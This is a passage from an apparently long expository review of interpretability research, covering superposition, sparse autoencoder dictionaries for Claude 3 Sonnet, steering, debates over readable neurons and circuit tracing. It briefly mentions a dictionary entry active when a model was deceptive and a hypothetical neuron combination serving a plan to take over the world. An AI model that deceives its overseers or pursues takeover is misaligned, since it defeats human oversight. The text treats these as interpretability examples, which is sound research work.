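How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If each of the three is independently active in one input out of a hundred, then 99 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. If each is active half the time, only 43 per cent do. The same principle holds for wide layers. To read k simultaneously active features with one linear map, a layer needs a width that grows roughly with k², according to Shi and colleagues, whereas a more elaborate search can manage with a width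 roughly proportional to k. In both cases, the total number of features adds only a logarithmic factor. A layer could therefore store far more features than it has units, provided that few are active at once. (Researchers dispute whether this is why many units respond to several unrelated things.)

### Probes for a named feature

If researchers already know which feature they are looking for, they can use a linear probe. They collect inputs with and without the feature, record the activations, and fit a weighted sum of the units that predicts whether the feature is present. This takes little compute and is often accurate, but it only finds features that someone has thought to look for. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a network that had learned to play the board game Othello. The network represented pieces as belonging to the player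 to move or to the opponent, but researchers had at first assumed that it represented them as black or white.

A probe can succeed on a feature the network does not use, because even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their inputs linearly readable. A probe can also miss a feature that is present. Shi and colleagues give an example with one unit and two features, A and B, where A adds 1 to the unit and B subtracts 1. If each feature independently occurs in 1 per cent of inputs, reading A from the positive values and B from the negative ones recovers about 99 per cent of the variance of each, with mistakes only when both occur. The best linear probe recovers no more than half of the variance, however rare the features are.

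### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without being given any names. It is a small second network that learns from a large collection of the first network's activations, and it has two parts. The encoder decides how strongly each entry in a dictionary applies to an activation h:

f_i = ReLU(e_i·h + a_i)

The decoder then adds up the directions of the active entries to produce a reconstruction ĥ:

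ĥ = c + Σ_i f_i·d_i

Training chooses the encoder weights e_i, the directions d_i and the constants a_i and c to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · Σ_i f_i·‖d_i‖

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active entries, with weight λ. This penalty keeps the autoencoder from spreading every activation thinly over the whole dictionary. It includes the length ‖d_i‖ because otherwise the autoencoder could shrink the penalty by making every f_i tiny and every direction long.

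This formula contains no term for meaning. Researchers hope that if an activation is a sum of a few features out of many, those features will provide the shortest accurate description of it. They usually call the resulting entries "features" too, which assumes that this has worked, so "entry" is the more neutral term.

People label the entries only after training. They collect the texts that activate an entry most strongly and look for what these have in common, or have a language model do this, since a dictionary can have millions of entries. They can test a label by having a language model predict from it when the entry will be active in texts that weren't used to choose the label.

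In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) extracted many interpretable entries from a one-layer language model. It was unclear whether the method would also work on models people actually used.

### The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model that Anthropic had released in March 2024. They used activations from halfway through the model, taken from the running total to which each layer adds its output. They trained three dictionaries of different sizes:

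| Entries | Entries never active in 10 million tokens | "San Francisco" entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | 11 |

On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token, and each dictionary explained at least 65 per cent of the variance of the activations.

One entry in the largest dictionary responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to images of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. Most entries also did not duplicate a single unit. In a random sample from the smallest dictionary, 82 per cent of entries had no correlation above 0.3 with any unit in the earlier layers.

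Another entry was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in short programs written in Python, C and Scheme. It did not respond to the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it responded to code that divided by zero or passed an invalid value to a function. Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents a broad range of errors in code, though probably not all of them.

They then tested some of these labels by steering, which means fixing an entry at a chosen value while the model runs. When they held the bridge entry at ten times its highest normal value, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. When they raised the code-error entry on a correct program, the model produced an error message. When they made the same entry strongly negative on the program with the misspelling, the model gave the output the program would have produced without the mistake. A third entry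 was active for functions that add numbers, including functions that do so only by calling another function. When they raised it, the model gave 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2.

These experiments are better evidence than the examples used to choose the labels. The researchers labeled each entry based on when it was active, and the label also predicted what happened when they activated the entry elsewhere. But the steering values were several times larger than any that occur normally, and Shi and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues tuned them by hand and selected successful examples to report. The experiments show that these directions can have the expected effects, but not how often the model relies on them or how many of the other entries would pass the same test.

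Scores for the average entry are harder to interpret. Templeton and colleagues found that a language model's descriptions predicted the activity of 100 random entries better than that of 100 random units. In 2026, however, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders but kept either the encoder or the dictionary directions fixed at random starting values, or let the directions move only slightly. According to Shi and colleagues, these autoencoders scored 0.87 on a test of how well descriptions predict activity, while ordinary ones scored 0.90. On a test of editing facts, Korznikov's autoencoders scored 0.73 and ordinary ones scored 0.72.

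The parts of the autoencoder that could still learn may explain much of this result. An entry with a random direction can have a readable label if the encoder learns to activate it on similar texts. The result casts doubt on using a good label as evidence that the autoencoder found a direction belonging to the network. But on at least one test, controlling how a small language model chose between two names in a sentence, an autoencoder with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones.

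### What the dictionaries miss

The largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is incomplete. The model could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found entries for only about 60 per cent of them. Concepts that appeared more often in text were more likely to have their own entries. They estimate that capturing a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion active entries. They think their dictionary was probably orders of magnitude short of a complete set, and that finding all the features in every layer with this method would take more computation than training the model.

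However, a concept without its own entry may still be present in the reconstruction. Templeton and colleagues point out that "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City. The difference between the activation and its reconstruction is a more direct measure of what is missing, and for Claude 3 Sonnet it was up to 35 per cent of the variance in the activations.

Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but perhaps only up to a point. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's openly available language models. For a dictionary of n entries, the unexplained share of the variance is

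0.186 + 2.708 · n^(−0.317)

This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 entries and 22 per cent for about a million. The percentage never falls below 18.6, though that limit is extrapolated beyond the sizes tested, and nobody has proved that a different method could not do better.

Researchers call this remainder dark matter. Part of it follows a pattern, so it may matter more than random noise would. Engels and colleagues could predict its size from the original activation with an R² between 0.70 and 0.95. Its direction was harder to predict, with average scores between 0.15 and 0.72 depending on the dictionary. Larger dictionaries also tended to do poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

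Some of the missing structure may be rare features for which the dictionary has no entry. Some may be present in nearly every input, and the autoencoder leaves it out because the penalty for keeping an entry active all the time would outweigh the gain in accuracy. The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate how strongly the features it finds are active. A better training method could fix the underestimates, but if part of the activation is dense, no sparse list of features will describe it completely.

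The share of variance also doesn't measure how much of the network's ability is missing from the reconstruction. In the earlier example, a feature with only 4 per cent of the variance decided the answer. To measure what is missing, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction and check how much worse the network's predictions become. Marks and colleagues (2025) found that leaving out the reconstruction errors in the running total severely disrupted a small language model.

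Braun and colleagues instead trained their autoencoders to preserve the model's predictions. Shi and colleagues report that replacing the model's activations with these autoencoders' reconstructions did less than 45 per cent of the damage that ordinary ones did with the same number of active entries. In one layer, an ordinary autoencoder had 593 entries clustered around a single high-variance direction, although disrupting that direction after the first token barely changed the model's output. A version trained both to preserve the predictions and to match activations in later layers had only two entries there.

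Conversely, a small part of an activation vector can have a large effect on the model's answers. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) separated the activation vectors for various concepts into two parts. One part consisted of a few directions chosen for how they affect the model's likelihood of producing particular words, and it contained a median of only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When the researchers exchanged this part for another concept's, the other concept appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they exchanged the much larger remainder. The experiment used private models, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication, but its result agrees with the one about the 593 entries.

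### A circle of weekdays

A dictionary entry has one direction and one amount, which suits a feature that can be more or less present. Days of the week, however, form a cycle in which Monday follows Sunday. One way to represent this is to place the days around a circle, so that moving forward two days means turning through two-sevenths of it. Each position on the circle has two coordinates, and neither alone identifies the day.

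Engels and colleagues found such circles for days and months in the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. They tested models on questions that required adding a number of days or months to a starting point. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying just the circular part of an activation from one question to another had most of the effect of copying the layer's whole activation, so the circle carried most of the information the models used at that point. This doesn't show that the models computed the answer by moving around the circle. GPT-2 small also had clear circles, but it answered only 8 of its 49 questions about days correctly.

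Researchers also dispute whether the circle is one feature or several. Prieto and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve one-dimensional features that tended to occur together. On that account, the twelve features are basic, and the circle results from compressing them.

A sparse autoencoder can describe a circle representing the days of the week by placing separate entries along it, perhaps one per day. Each entry would have an accurate label, such as "Tuesday", and together the entries would reconstruct the activations well. But the order of the days would appear only in the angles between the entries' directions, which a list of labels omits. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Bhalla and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B in which autoencoders covered such curved shapes with many more entries than the shapes had dimensions. When the shape represented calendar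 years, most of the autoencoders had some entries for particular decades and others for particular final digits.

Some newer methods allow more than one direction per entry. In 2026, Fel and colleagues used small blocks of directions for networks that recognise or generate images, and could change a generated image by moving within a block. This keeps related directions together, but the explanation must then describe a shape and what moving along it means, rather than just name a concept.

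### Different dictionaries for the same activations

The three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have different numbers of entries for "San Francisco". If the extra entries stand for real subdivisions of the concept, the larger dictionary is more detailed. But the training formula can also produce extra entries when there are no more subdivisions to find. Makelov and colleagues (2025) considered artificial data with two underlying features. For a wide range of penalties, a randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 entries scored better on the training formula than the best two-entry dictionary.

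The penalty can also make a correctly labelled entry fail to respond when it should. Suppose "starts with S" has direction w_1, "is the word *short*" has direction w_2, and the two are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "short" is then w_1 + w_2. A dictionary with these two directions needs both entries for "short", so the penalty is 2 (leaving out the factor λ). If the second entry's direction is instead w_1 + w_2, the encoder can leave the first entry inactive on "short". Reconstruction is still exact for every word, but the penalty for "short" falls to √2, or about 1.41.

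Chanin and colleagues (2025) call this absorption and constructed a similar example. They also found a real case in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller relative of the Google model mentioned above. An entry for words starting with S was not active on "short". An entry specific to that word carried the information about the letter instead, and removing it greatly reduced the model's preference for the right letter. Absorption is especially troublesome for explanations because the label "starts with S" looks correct when one checks the words on which the entry is active, which do all start with S. To find the gap, one has to check whether the entry is active on other words that start with S. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that this second check, on whether an entry is active for everything its label covers, was harder to do rigorously.

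A newer design, the Matryoshka autoencoder, requires the first part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own, then requires the same of larger and larger parts. The general entries therefore have to represent their features even where more specific entries also apply. In a test on first letters, this design reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. But the design imposes the order from general to specific, so finding that order in the dictionary is no evidence that the network has it.

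Leask and colleagues (2025) tested whether dictionaries of different sizes contain the same basic parts. They took entries from a large dictionary that resembled nothing in a smaller one and added them to the smaller one. This reduced the reconstruction error by about 10 per cent, so the smaller dictionary had missed something. They also trained a second autoencoder on the directions in a dictionary of 49,152 entries. It explained 55 per cent of the variance in those directions, using about four of its own 2,304 entries for each. They took this to mean that many of the larger dictionary's entries were combinations of simpler concepts. But they tested only the geometry of the directions, so the result does not show that the network itself combines the simpler concepts.

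Retraining the same autoencoder from a different random start can also change its dictionary, though the amount of change depends on the setup. When Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of only 3,072 entries, 94 per cent of the entries in the first had a close match in the second. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the entries that recurred across runs carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The unstable entries mostly responded to rare, superficial properties of the text. As a group, they covered much the same part of the activation space in each run, but divided it differently. A claim about one unstable entry may therefore be false of the next dictionary, even if a claim about the whole group remains true.

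These comparisons would be easier to judge if researchers knew the true directions. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. Shi and colleagues report that two common types of autoencoder explained about 67 per cent of the variance in one setting but closely matched only three of the 3,200 directions. Another type recovered 99.9 per cent of them in the same setting. It is therefore possible in some cases to extract the true directions from a layer that has more directions than dimensions, but the share of variance explained may not show whether the extraction has failed.

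### Practical tests against simple probes

Researchers can also ask whether a dictionary helps with a task, even if its entries aren't exactly the network's own features. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests missing from the detector's training examples. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Partly because of this result, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority for the time being.

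Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested a dictionary of readable concepts under four conditions that should favour it: few examples, very uneven categories, wrong labels, and test data that differed from the training data. Detectors built from dictionary entries did best on some datasets, but an ordinary statistical classifier working directly on the activations did better on average under all four conditions. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they write that promising results for autoencoders had repeatedly misled them, and that the advantage disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare against.

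These results make sense if the reconstruction loses relevant information that a probe on the original activation can still use. Experiments on a network trained on chess games suggest that this happens. Shi and colleagues report that linear probes identified the state of the board almost perfectly, scoring 0.98, while rebuilding the board from the most precise entries of the best dictionaries scored 0.85. Dictionaries for a network with random weights scored only 0.01, so those for the trained network had captured a great deal of real information, though less than probes for properties named in advance.

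However, someone has to name that property beforehand. Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary's main advantage is that it can reveal concepts nobody expected, such as an entry for inner conflict that was active when the model was being deceptive. They also could not interpret directions obtained by subtracting a few negative examples from positive ones by looking at the texts that activated them, and these directions mostly failed to steer the model as intended. The tests by Smith, Kantamneni and their colleagues used targets chosen beforehand, so they provide little evidence about this kind of discovery.

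Later work also weakened one of the negative results. In a 2025 comparison by Wu and colleagues, using dictionary entries to steer a model towards 500 chosen concepts scored 0.165 out of 2, while asking the model in the prompt scored 0.894. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) kept the dictionary approach but used labelled examples to choose the entries. This brought the results close to those of a method that retrains part of the model, though still below prompting. Some of the earlier failure therefore came from choosing the wrong entries, but the fix relied on labelled examples, which dictionaries were supposed to make unnecessary.

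### Is this the hidden code?

Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden discrete code would undermine their case against beliefs, and dictionary entries have some of the properties of such a code. The entries are not visible in individual units, many have recognisable content, and one can be active while millions of others are inactive. When the code-error entry is active and the addition entry is not, there is a definite answer to which of the two was involved, whereas there was no such answer for Clouseau's beliefs.

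However, most entries represent concepts rather than whole propositions. The code-error entry is closer to a belief, because activating it makes the model act as if it had judged that the code contains a mistake. But that judgement is about the text the model is currently processing. A dictionary of activations would contain nothing about an idle belief, like Clouseau's about the train.

The code is also less definite than a word processor's, from which any two engineers who understand the system would decode the same sentence. Two dictionaries can describe the same activation about equally well with different features, and nobody has shown that either contains the features the network actually uses.

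Network A shows why a readable dictionary is not enough. We could write a dictionary with one entry for each hidden pattern its 16 training sentences produce. Only one entry would be active at a time, every label would be correct, and the dictionary would reconstruct the 16 activations perfectly. But the weights would be as entangled as before, and we couldn't use the dictionary to delete one sentence without affecting the others. The dictionary would completely encode the network's momentary states, but it would not answer the argument about its stored beliefs.

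A code for stored beliefs would have to be in the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) developed a method to look for one. They divided about 28 million weights of a small language model into 38,912 simple components, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes another. For each input, the method marks most components as unimportant, and training requires that removing any combination of these not change the model's output. Clouseau's unused belief about the train would have to pass the same test, since removing it should not change his conclusion.

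Shi and colleagues report that the number of components in use stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000 when they varied the number allowed from half to four times as many. This is some evidence that the number in use depends on the network and not on the size of the dictionary, unlike the number of entries for San Francisco. But the components did not fully pass the test of idleness, because Bushnaq and colleagues searched deliberately and found combinations of supposedly unimportant components whose removal changed the output drastically.

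## Can the network's own neurons be read without translation?

Sparse autoencoders and weight components translate a network into parts learned in a second round of training, and another run can produce different parts. This problem would not arise if people could read the network's own units. Most researchers have assumed they can't, because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports a current consensus that interpreting a model requires moving beyond individual neurons.

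On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay disputing this consensus. Cammarata works at Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, and he co-wrote some of the papers whose evidence he now thinks the field misread. He calls the essay informal and a working hypothesis, and says a technical paper will follow.

The dispute is about why unrelated things would share a neuron. If the cause is superposition, all that matters is that they rarely occur together. Many groupings would then work about equally well, so knowing what a neuron groups would tell us almost nothing. Cammarata thinks a neuron instead starts with one thing and extends to things that resemble it, which he calls recursive generalization. In his example, a neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

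The existence of polysemantic neurons can't settle the matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that superposition implies such neurons but remains a hypothesis for large language models. Shi and colleagues mention rotated axes and redundancy from training noise as competing explanations, and say that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained network. *MonoQPM* (2026) describes a classifier whose structure prevents superposition among its final features, yet some of those features are polysemantic. Superposition is therefore not the only possible cause, though *MonoQPM* still split the features rather than looking for a shared meaning.

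### The cat-and-car neuron and the car-and-dog circuit

One famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata had seen the images that activate it hundreds of times before he asked what single thing they might show, and he saw almost at once that they share a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its value the other way. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables too, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

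Like any label, "V shape" needs support from pictures that did not suggest it. The pool table and the snail's shell provide such support if Cammarata predicted the neuron's responses before looking, but it is unclear from these accounts whether he did. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they share. Testing the neuron on a bare V on a blank page would help show how much of its response depends on the shape alone.

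The other example is a circuit, a set of units and connections that together carry out a task. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog neurons. *Zoom In*, their paper with colleagues, presented this as superposition. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to read back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no second published circuit with the right structure. If he is right, the field has lost its standard example of superposition in a real circuit. That wouldn't show that networks never store features this way, since there may be examples researchers haven't found.

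Some evidence from InceptionV1 also suggests that its neurons are not a complete list of its features. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers, where researchers had already found neurons that detect curves at various angles. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors for angles that the neurons did not cover, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler features. This was a very early report based on selected examples.

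### Retraining InceptionV1

When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames weak tools and an architecture that made the later layers "overflow". He retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, using design changes that others had introduced to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons became easy to interpret. He also finds the rest of the network broadly legible, so the result isn't limited to the last layer, whose neurons might be expected to match named things because they feed the network's answers directly.

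Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the smallest had coarser neurons. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one had separate neurons for many specific cars. If networks pack unrelated things together because they are short of space, the smallest versions should instead have had the most confusing neurons.

This is the best evidence in the essay because it tests the two explanations against each other in a network larger than a toy model. Its weakness is that it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as easy to interpret, but Cammarata has put the retrained network online, where others can check his labels.

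### Counting readable neurons in language models

Cammarata contrasts two discouraging results from 2023 with a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba. In the audit, about 90 per cent of neuron poles (the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity) had one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. He reports similar findings for models with trillions of parameters.

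| Network | Year | What was judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-layer language model | 2023 | Neurons | Median score of 0 out of 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2023 | Neurons | About 1.7% interpretable |
| GPT-2 XL | 2026 | 500 random neurons | About 70% with one main meaning |
| Qwen3-32B | 2026 | Neuron poles | About 90% with one main job |

In the first row, from Bricken and colleagues' study, a score of 0 meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

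The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, points out that the figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and the first counts neurons while the second counts poles. Counting poles is more generous, since a neuron with two unrelated poles can count as two successes. If 90 per cent of poles have one job and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles have one job each in only 81 per cent of neurons.

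The two results for GPT-2 XL are more informative because they come from the same network. The difference between them must come from better tools, a looser standard, or both, since the architecture is the same and a random sample of 500 is accurate to within about four percentage points, too precise for chance to explain the gap. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a neuron with one meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" shows the difficulty, because it has one history but a reader who wants to predict when it will be active needs the whole list.

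Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on the thresholds chosen and on what counts as one thing. These choices matter most for weak activations. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. His tool also reported some unrelated jobs for this neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat", which the tool missed because it used only the preceding text. From small samples that he examined more closely, he estimates that about 97 per cent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when strongly activated. This is a weaker claim than saying that each has one job, since a neuron with two related jobs would also qualify.

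One of Cammarata's cases is especially convincing because anybody could check it. A neuron in a frontier language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr". Because the decoding follows fixed rules, the result is much less open to flattering interpretation than a set of photographs is.

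The problem of thresholds affects learned features as well as neurons. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that when strong activations are rare, examples chosen by a hard cut-off on activation tend to lie just above it. A small change in the cut-off can then replace many of the examples and make the feature seem to mean something else. *Curve Detectors*, an earlier study of InceptionV1, classified images from many levels of activation and found that weak responses, to images such as edges and angles, were a natural extension of detecting curves. The researchers concluded that any second function would have to be rare. Repeating such a study for every neuron in a language model would take far more work than labelling each from its strongest examples.

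### Asking people to compare neurons and directions

*Local vs distributed representations* (2024) reports three experiments on whether people find single neurons or learned directions easier to understand. The researchers chose 80 neurons from 43 layers of ResNet50, another image-recognition network. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, used a dictionary method to break the layer's activations on those images into a few directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

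In each trial, a participant saw nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activated a neuron or direction, and nine on the left that activated it very little. Two more images appeared in the middle, and the participant had to choose the one that shared visual elements with the images on the right. Guessing would be right half the time. Each person did 40 trials, all with neurons or all with directions. The three experiments collected 15,720 responses from a pool of 560 people.

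Participants in the first experiment could sometimes succeed without understanding the feature, for example by noticing that the images on the left all showed monkeys. So the second experiment matched the kinds of object on the two sides as closely as possible. The third added synthetic images designed to show what a neuron or direction responds to.

People found the directions significantly easier to interpret than the neurons, especially in the deepest layers. The researchers also set each neuron or direction to zero and measured how far the network's output score fell. By this measure, the directions mattered more to the network's decisions.

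These results count against the claim that a newcomer can simply read the neurons of an ordinary image network. They are weaker evidence that the neurons have no single meaning, because the task measures what people notice in a few seconds, and even Cammarata took years to see the V shape. The comparison also favours the directions in one respect, because each direction captured only the most common pattern among the images that activated a neuron most strongly. That pattern is easier to recognise than the whole neuron, but it leaves the neuron's other images unexplained. Running the same experiments on Cammarata's retrained network would show whether the directions' advantage disappears when the deep layers have learned properly.

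### Do the original axes matter?

If superposition groups features on neurons arbitrarily, two separately trained networks should group them differently. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on 12 language models in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*. They gave two models the same sentences and paired each unit in one with the unit in the other whose activity matched it best. They then measured how strongly the paired units correlated on other sentences, and repeated the procedure after randomly rotating one model's axes. If the axes are arbitrary, the rotation should not change the correlations.

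The average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small difference, but it was higher for the original axes in all 12 comparisons. The original axes also matched human brain activity better in every model, and in most models they matched features such as grammatical correctness and how pleasant a word's meaning is. But the best rotation de Varda and colleagues found did better than the original axes in every case, usually by a wide margin. Individual units therefore carry some meaning that a random direction would not, but they are far from the most readable directions.

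Training produces most of this effect. In the Pythia family of models, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and 0.014 after training.

The test does not directly contradict Cammarata, because it examines units in the running total to which each layer adds its output. His neurons are inside the layers, where each unit's activation function gives the original axes a special role from the start. De Varda and colleagues also point out that an axis can be better than a random one without having a single meaning.

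### Networks designed to be readable

If ordinary training leaves a network partly unreadable, another option is to change the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which most of the weights are zero. (A transformer is the type of network behind most language models.) In these models, a neuron has only a few connections, so there are far fewer to follow when tracing a computation.

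To compare these models with ordinary ones, the researchers removed as much of each model as they could while keeping its performance on a simple task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. When the researchers removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell severely, so those parts were necessary for it. They could make the circuits as accurate as they liked, but only by including more connections, so a circuit's size depends partly on how much error the reader will accept.

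A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), extends the idea from neurons to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. But the same weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so a correct explanation of its role in one task may not cover its role in others.

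The 16-fold comparison doesn't show how much performance a model loses by being made readable in this way, because it matched the models on how well they predict text. The follow-up reports only that sparse models keep some of their language ability. A network with most of its weights fixed at zero has fewer ways to fit its training data than an ordinary network of the same size, so it would normally need to be larger to perform equally well. The OpenAI researchers also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", which convert the activations of one model into those of the other. Researchers can then read the sparse model to explain the dense one, but this requires the translation that reading native neurons was supposed to avoid.

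Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, argue for designs that keep features from interacting unless the interaction greatly improves prediction. They did not train such a network themselves. One of their models for the idea is an additive formula:

y = β_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_n(x_n)

Each input x_i contributes separately to the answer y, and a reader can inspect each function f_i on its own. These models compete well with neural networks on tables of data, especially small ones, but they can't capture effects that depend on combinations of inputs. They can't even learn the facts about dogs and fish that Ramsey and colleagues taught to Network A. Adding a term for the combination of animal and property solves this, but the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, there are 190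 pairs and over a million combinations of all sizes.

Seet and colleagues also describe a training method by Liu and colleagues that penalizes long connections between neurons. It made networks more modular and easier to interpret with little loss of performance, but only on small tasks. Seet and colleagues themselves propose hardware with slow links between its parts, which would force networks to do more of their work locally. Each part would then have to perform more complicated functions, so some of the difficulty could move from the connections into the parts. They would limit this by penalizing complicated interactions. They doubt that the industry would give up performance for interpretability alone, but hope that lower energy use would make the change worthwhile.

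### From a readable neuron to a readable computation

The input units of any image-recognition network can be read without translation, since each holds the brightness or colour of one pixel, but knowing this explains almost nothing about how the network recognises a cat. Labelling neurons "whiskers" and "pointed ear" would explain much more, but we would still have to know how later neurons combine these features.

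One difficulty is that later neurons receive a neuron's weak activations as well as its strong ones. Suppose a neuron has the value 10 on one token in 10,000, where its label fits, and 0.1 on 5,000 of the others. The labelled token accounts for two-thirds of the sum of the squared values (100 out of 150), but only 2 per cent of the sum of the values (10 out of 510). The weak values might cancel out, be too small to matter, or add up across thousands of neurons, and the label doesn't show which.

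Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. A neuron for pointed objects might help carry out a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks, and nobody would learn this from either label. Cammarata expects understanding to get easier as it accumulates, because each explained neuron limits what its neighbours could be doing. That is plausible for neurons with a few strong connections, but less so where thousands of weak connections determine the result.

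Some computations in language models seem to depend on small groups of neurons. *Language model circuits are sparse in the neuron basis*, which de Varda and colleagues cite, found that circuits traced through neurons were as sparse as those built from sparse autoencoder features. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that support a common computation, without specifying the computation in advance. The search found thousands of groups, for tasks such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3 per cent of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of both necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The other prompts may need larger groups, or groups the search missed.

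Neurons are also only one part of a language model. Attention, which moves information between tokens, works differently from the neurons inside the layers, and the running total has no curve acting on each unit. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico* reports that Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, considers the neurons fairly tractable already but expects researchers to need other tools for attention and the running total. He favours breaking the attention weights into simpler components and using a method that finds groups of directions in the running total.

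## Do the extracted parts explain what the network does?

A correct label for a neuron or dictionary entry identifies information present at one point in a network, but later layers may ignore that information. Testing whether they use it requires an intervention, such as forcing unit 2 of Hinton's network to a new value.

Interventions can mislead too. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit 1 is 1 for French sentences and 0 for all others, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit 2 is always 0, and the output equals its value. The direction halfway between the two axes separates French sentences from the rest. If a researcher takes an English sentence, with activation (0, 0), and gives it the French value along that direction, the activation becomes (½, ½) and the output rises from 0 to ½, even though the network's normal output for French is 0. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux,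 Portet and colleagues, 2025) mentions a debate over such cases, in which an intervention activates a pathway that is normally dormant. The researcher can detect the mistake here by copying in the whole French activation, (1, 0), which leaves the output at 0.

An unchanged output can be just as misleading, because a second part may do the same job as the part the researcher removed.

### From Dallas to Austin

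Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieve the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) investigates which of these happens.

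They first studied a surrogate for the model, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe in detail. Each layer of Haiku has a block of neurons that reads the running total and adds a result to it. A sparse autoencoder only rebuilds an activation, whereas a transcoder learns to predict a block's output from its input, and so imitates a step of the computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the running total at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's block and of every later one. The predicted output of the block in layer ℓ is

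ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{m ≤ ℓ} D_{m→ℓ} · a_m

where a_m lists the activity of the features that read at layer m, and D_{m→ℓ} holds the weights with which they write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the prediction error over all layers plus a penalty for active features. The transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

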